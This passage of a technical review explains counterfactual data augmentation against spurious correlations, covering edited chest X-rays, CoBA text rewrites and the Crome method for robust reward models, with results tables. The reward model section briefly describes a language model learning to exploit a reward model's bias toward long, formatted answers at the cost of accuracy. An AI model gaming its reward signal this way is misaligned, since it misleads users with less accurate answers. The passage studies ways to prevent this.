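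For every real X-ray they added one synthetic X-ray, with the proportions of sick and healthy people reversed within each sex. They compared edited versions of real X-rays with entirely new images sampled from the generator. The table shows the AUROC when all training images had labels and the generator followed a causal diagram:

| Bias level | No synthetic images | Sampled images | Edited images |
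|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no bias) | 0.914 | 0.918 | 0.916 |
| 0.8 | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.876 |
| 0.9 | 0.851 | 0.835 | 0.850 |
| 0.95 | 0.818 | 0.831 | 0.843 |

At a bias of 0.95, the edited images recovered about a quarter of the accuracy lost to the bias, and at 0.9 they made no difference. When the bias was complete, the AUROC stayed between about 0.50 and 0.53 with or without synthetic images. The generator's training data contained no healthy women or sick men, so it could not separate the parts of an X-ray that reflect sex from those that reflect disease. Regression has the same problem when the confounder and the outcome always coincide.

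Synthetic images helped more when few of the training images had labels, but not mainly by removing bias. With 1 per cent of labels, sampled images raised the AUROC from 0.783 to 0.872 when there was no bias, but only from 0.728 to 0.762 at a bias of 0.95. Much of the benefit must therefore come from having more labelled examples. Ibrahim and colleagues found that edited images were more realistic and sampled ones more varied, which they think is why editing tended to work better with many labels and sampling with few.

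They also compared three rules for what else should change when one attribute is edited. The first keeps all other recorded attributes fixed. The second changes everything associated with the edited attribute. The third changes only the edited attribute's effects, according to a causal diagram in which age influences effusion and both influence lung volume.

The second rule can create a new bias because effusion is more common in old age. Editing an image to make a sick patient healthy also makes the patient younger, so the synthetic images exaggerate the link between age and disease. Ibrahim and colleagues tested the resulting classifiers on X-rays from another database. The AUROC gap between the best and worst age groups was 0.087 without synthetic images, 0.077 with images edited under the second rule, and 0.067 with images edited under the causal rule.

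The causal rule needs a correct diagram. In a test on coloured digits, reversing the diagram's arrows made the rule's results about as bad in each case as those of the worse of the other two rules. Even under the causal rule, 31 per cent of X-ray images changed in whether effusion appeared to be present when only the lung volume should have changed.

### Rewriting text

*CoBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes how early studies had people rewrite text examples to change the label with as few other changes as possible. Later studies automated this with fixed rules and then with language models. These rewrites change the cause of the label. For example, a film review rewritten from positive to negative still mentions the same actors and genre, so those words lose their association with the label.

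Small edits can also remove associations that a classifier should use. Suppose the phrase "I watched it twice" appears in 90 positive reviews and 10 negative ones. If rewriters flip each review's sentiment by changing words such as "wonderful" to "terrible" but leave that phrase alone, the combined data contain it in 100 positive and 100 negative reviews. A classifier then learns to ignore the phrase, although it is real evidence that someone liked the film. Rewriting breaks the association, spurious or not, between the label and everything the rewriter leaves unchanged. An incomplete edit can therefore make a classifier less accurate on reviews where the opinion is expressed through phrases the rewriters left alone.

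Jin and colleagues warn that minimal edits also lack variety, which can lead to overfitting. Their method, CoBA, makes larger changes:

1. A language model breaks the text into short statements, each with a subject, a predicate and an object.
2. Several classifiers, trained on the original data, each identify the words that most influence their predictions.
3. Words that matter to most of the classifiers count as real evidence. Words that matter to only a few count as possibly spurious.
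4. The language model rewrites the statements with real evidence to fit a different label, and keeps those with possibly spurious words.
5. After some reordering and deletion of the other statements, the language model turns the result back into ordinary text.

The rule in step 3 is questionable because all the classifiers learn from the same data, so a strong spurious association is likely to influence most of them. CoBA would then treat the spurious words as real evidence and change them along with the label, which preserves the association. However, Jin and colleagues found that four classifiers often focused on different words, and they let users add known spurious words by hand.

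One test used reviews that people had rewritten to reverse the label. A classifier trained on the original film reviews labelled only 52.3 per cent of these correctly, although it scored 91.5 per cent on ordinary reviews. Adding CoBA's rewrites to the training data raised the score on the human rewrites to 87.2 per cent. Adding rewrites from AutoCAD, an automatic method that makes smaller edits, raised it to 86.1 per cent, so CoBA's larger edits made little difference. Both results show that training on the added rewrites reduced the classifier's reliance on words that stay the same when the label changes.

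CoBA also raised the AUROC from 63.2 to 83.2 per cent when the classifier was trained on one set of film reviews and tested on another. But AugGPT, which produces varied text without trying to break spurious associations, reached 83.0 per cent, so most of the improvement probably came from greater variety in the training data. CoBA's advantage over AugGPT was somewhat larger on Yelp reviews, where it reached 74.0 per cent compared with 71.6.

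### Reward models

A reward model scores answers so that developers can train a language model to give better ones. It learns from pairs of answers to the same question, in which people have marked the one they prefer. Preferred answers are often longer or better formatted, so a reward model may learn to reward length and formatting, and the language model may then learn to give longer, more formatted answers that are less accurate.

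The features cause the outcome in this task, because people read the answers before judging them. Chaibub Neto's correction cannot give stable predictions for new cases when features cause the outcome. Editing answers does not require an equation for their features, but someone has to judge each edited pair.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use a language model for both the edits and the list of qualities that matter, such as factual accuracy. Their method, Crome, adds two kinds of pairs to the training data. In a causal pair, the language model has made one answer better or worse in a single quality, and the reward model should prefer the better version. In a neutral pair, the two answers should receive equal scores. For a difference in scores of Δ, the training penalty for a neutral pair is

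−½·[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

where σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a probability of preference. The penalty is smallest when Δ is zero.

Neutral pairs are difficult to write because paraphrasing an answer can accidentally change its content as well as its style. Srivastava and colleagues instead take two existing answers and attach them to an unrelated question. Neither answer addresses that question, so differences in length or style should not affect the score. This also helps when causal edits have side effects. If making an answer clearer also makes it longer, the same two answers appear as a tie under the unrelated question. However, a reward model could learn to give all irrelevant answers the same score and still favour long answers to the right question.

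In practice the neutral pairs helped. Every version of Crome that included them did better than one with causal pairs alone. Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons to the data. The table shows accuracy in per cent on RewardBench, a standard test, for reward models built on the language model Gemma-2-9B that compare two answers directly:

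| Reward model | Overall | Ordinary chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2 | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 |
| RRM | 82.5 | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 |
| Crome | 87.8 | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

The gains were largest in safety and reasoning. They were smaller for reward models that score each answer separately, where overall accuracy was 85.5 per cent for Crome and 83.5 per cent for RRM, and Crome did worse than RRM on difficult chat questions.

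A second test, reWordBench, makes changes that should not affect the judgement, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. Among models that compare answers directly, Crome was more accurate than the alternatives on 21 of 23 kinds of change. But its accuracy fell by 19.8 per cent relative to the first test, compared with 21.5 per cent for RRM. Most of Crome's advantage on the altered questions therefore came from higher accuracy in general, and only a little from lower sensitivity to irrelevant changes.

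Some of that improvement may come from the language model that wrote the edits. Crome scored 87.8 per cent on the first test when Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote them, and 85.2 per cent when the smaller, openly available Gemma-3-27B did. The lower score was still above RRM's 82.5 per cent. Like the oracle teacher for images, the language model adds knowledge, absent from the original preference data, about what makes an answer good.
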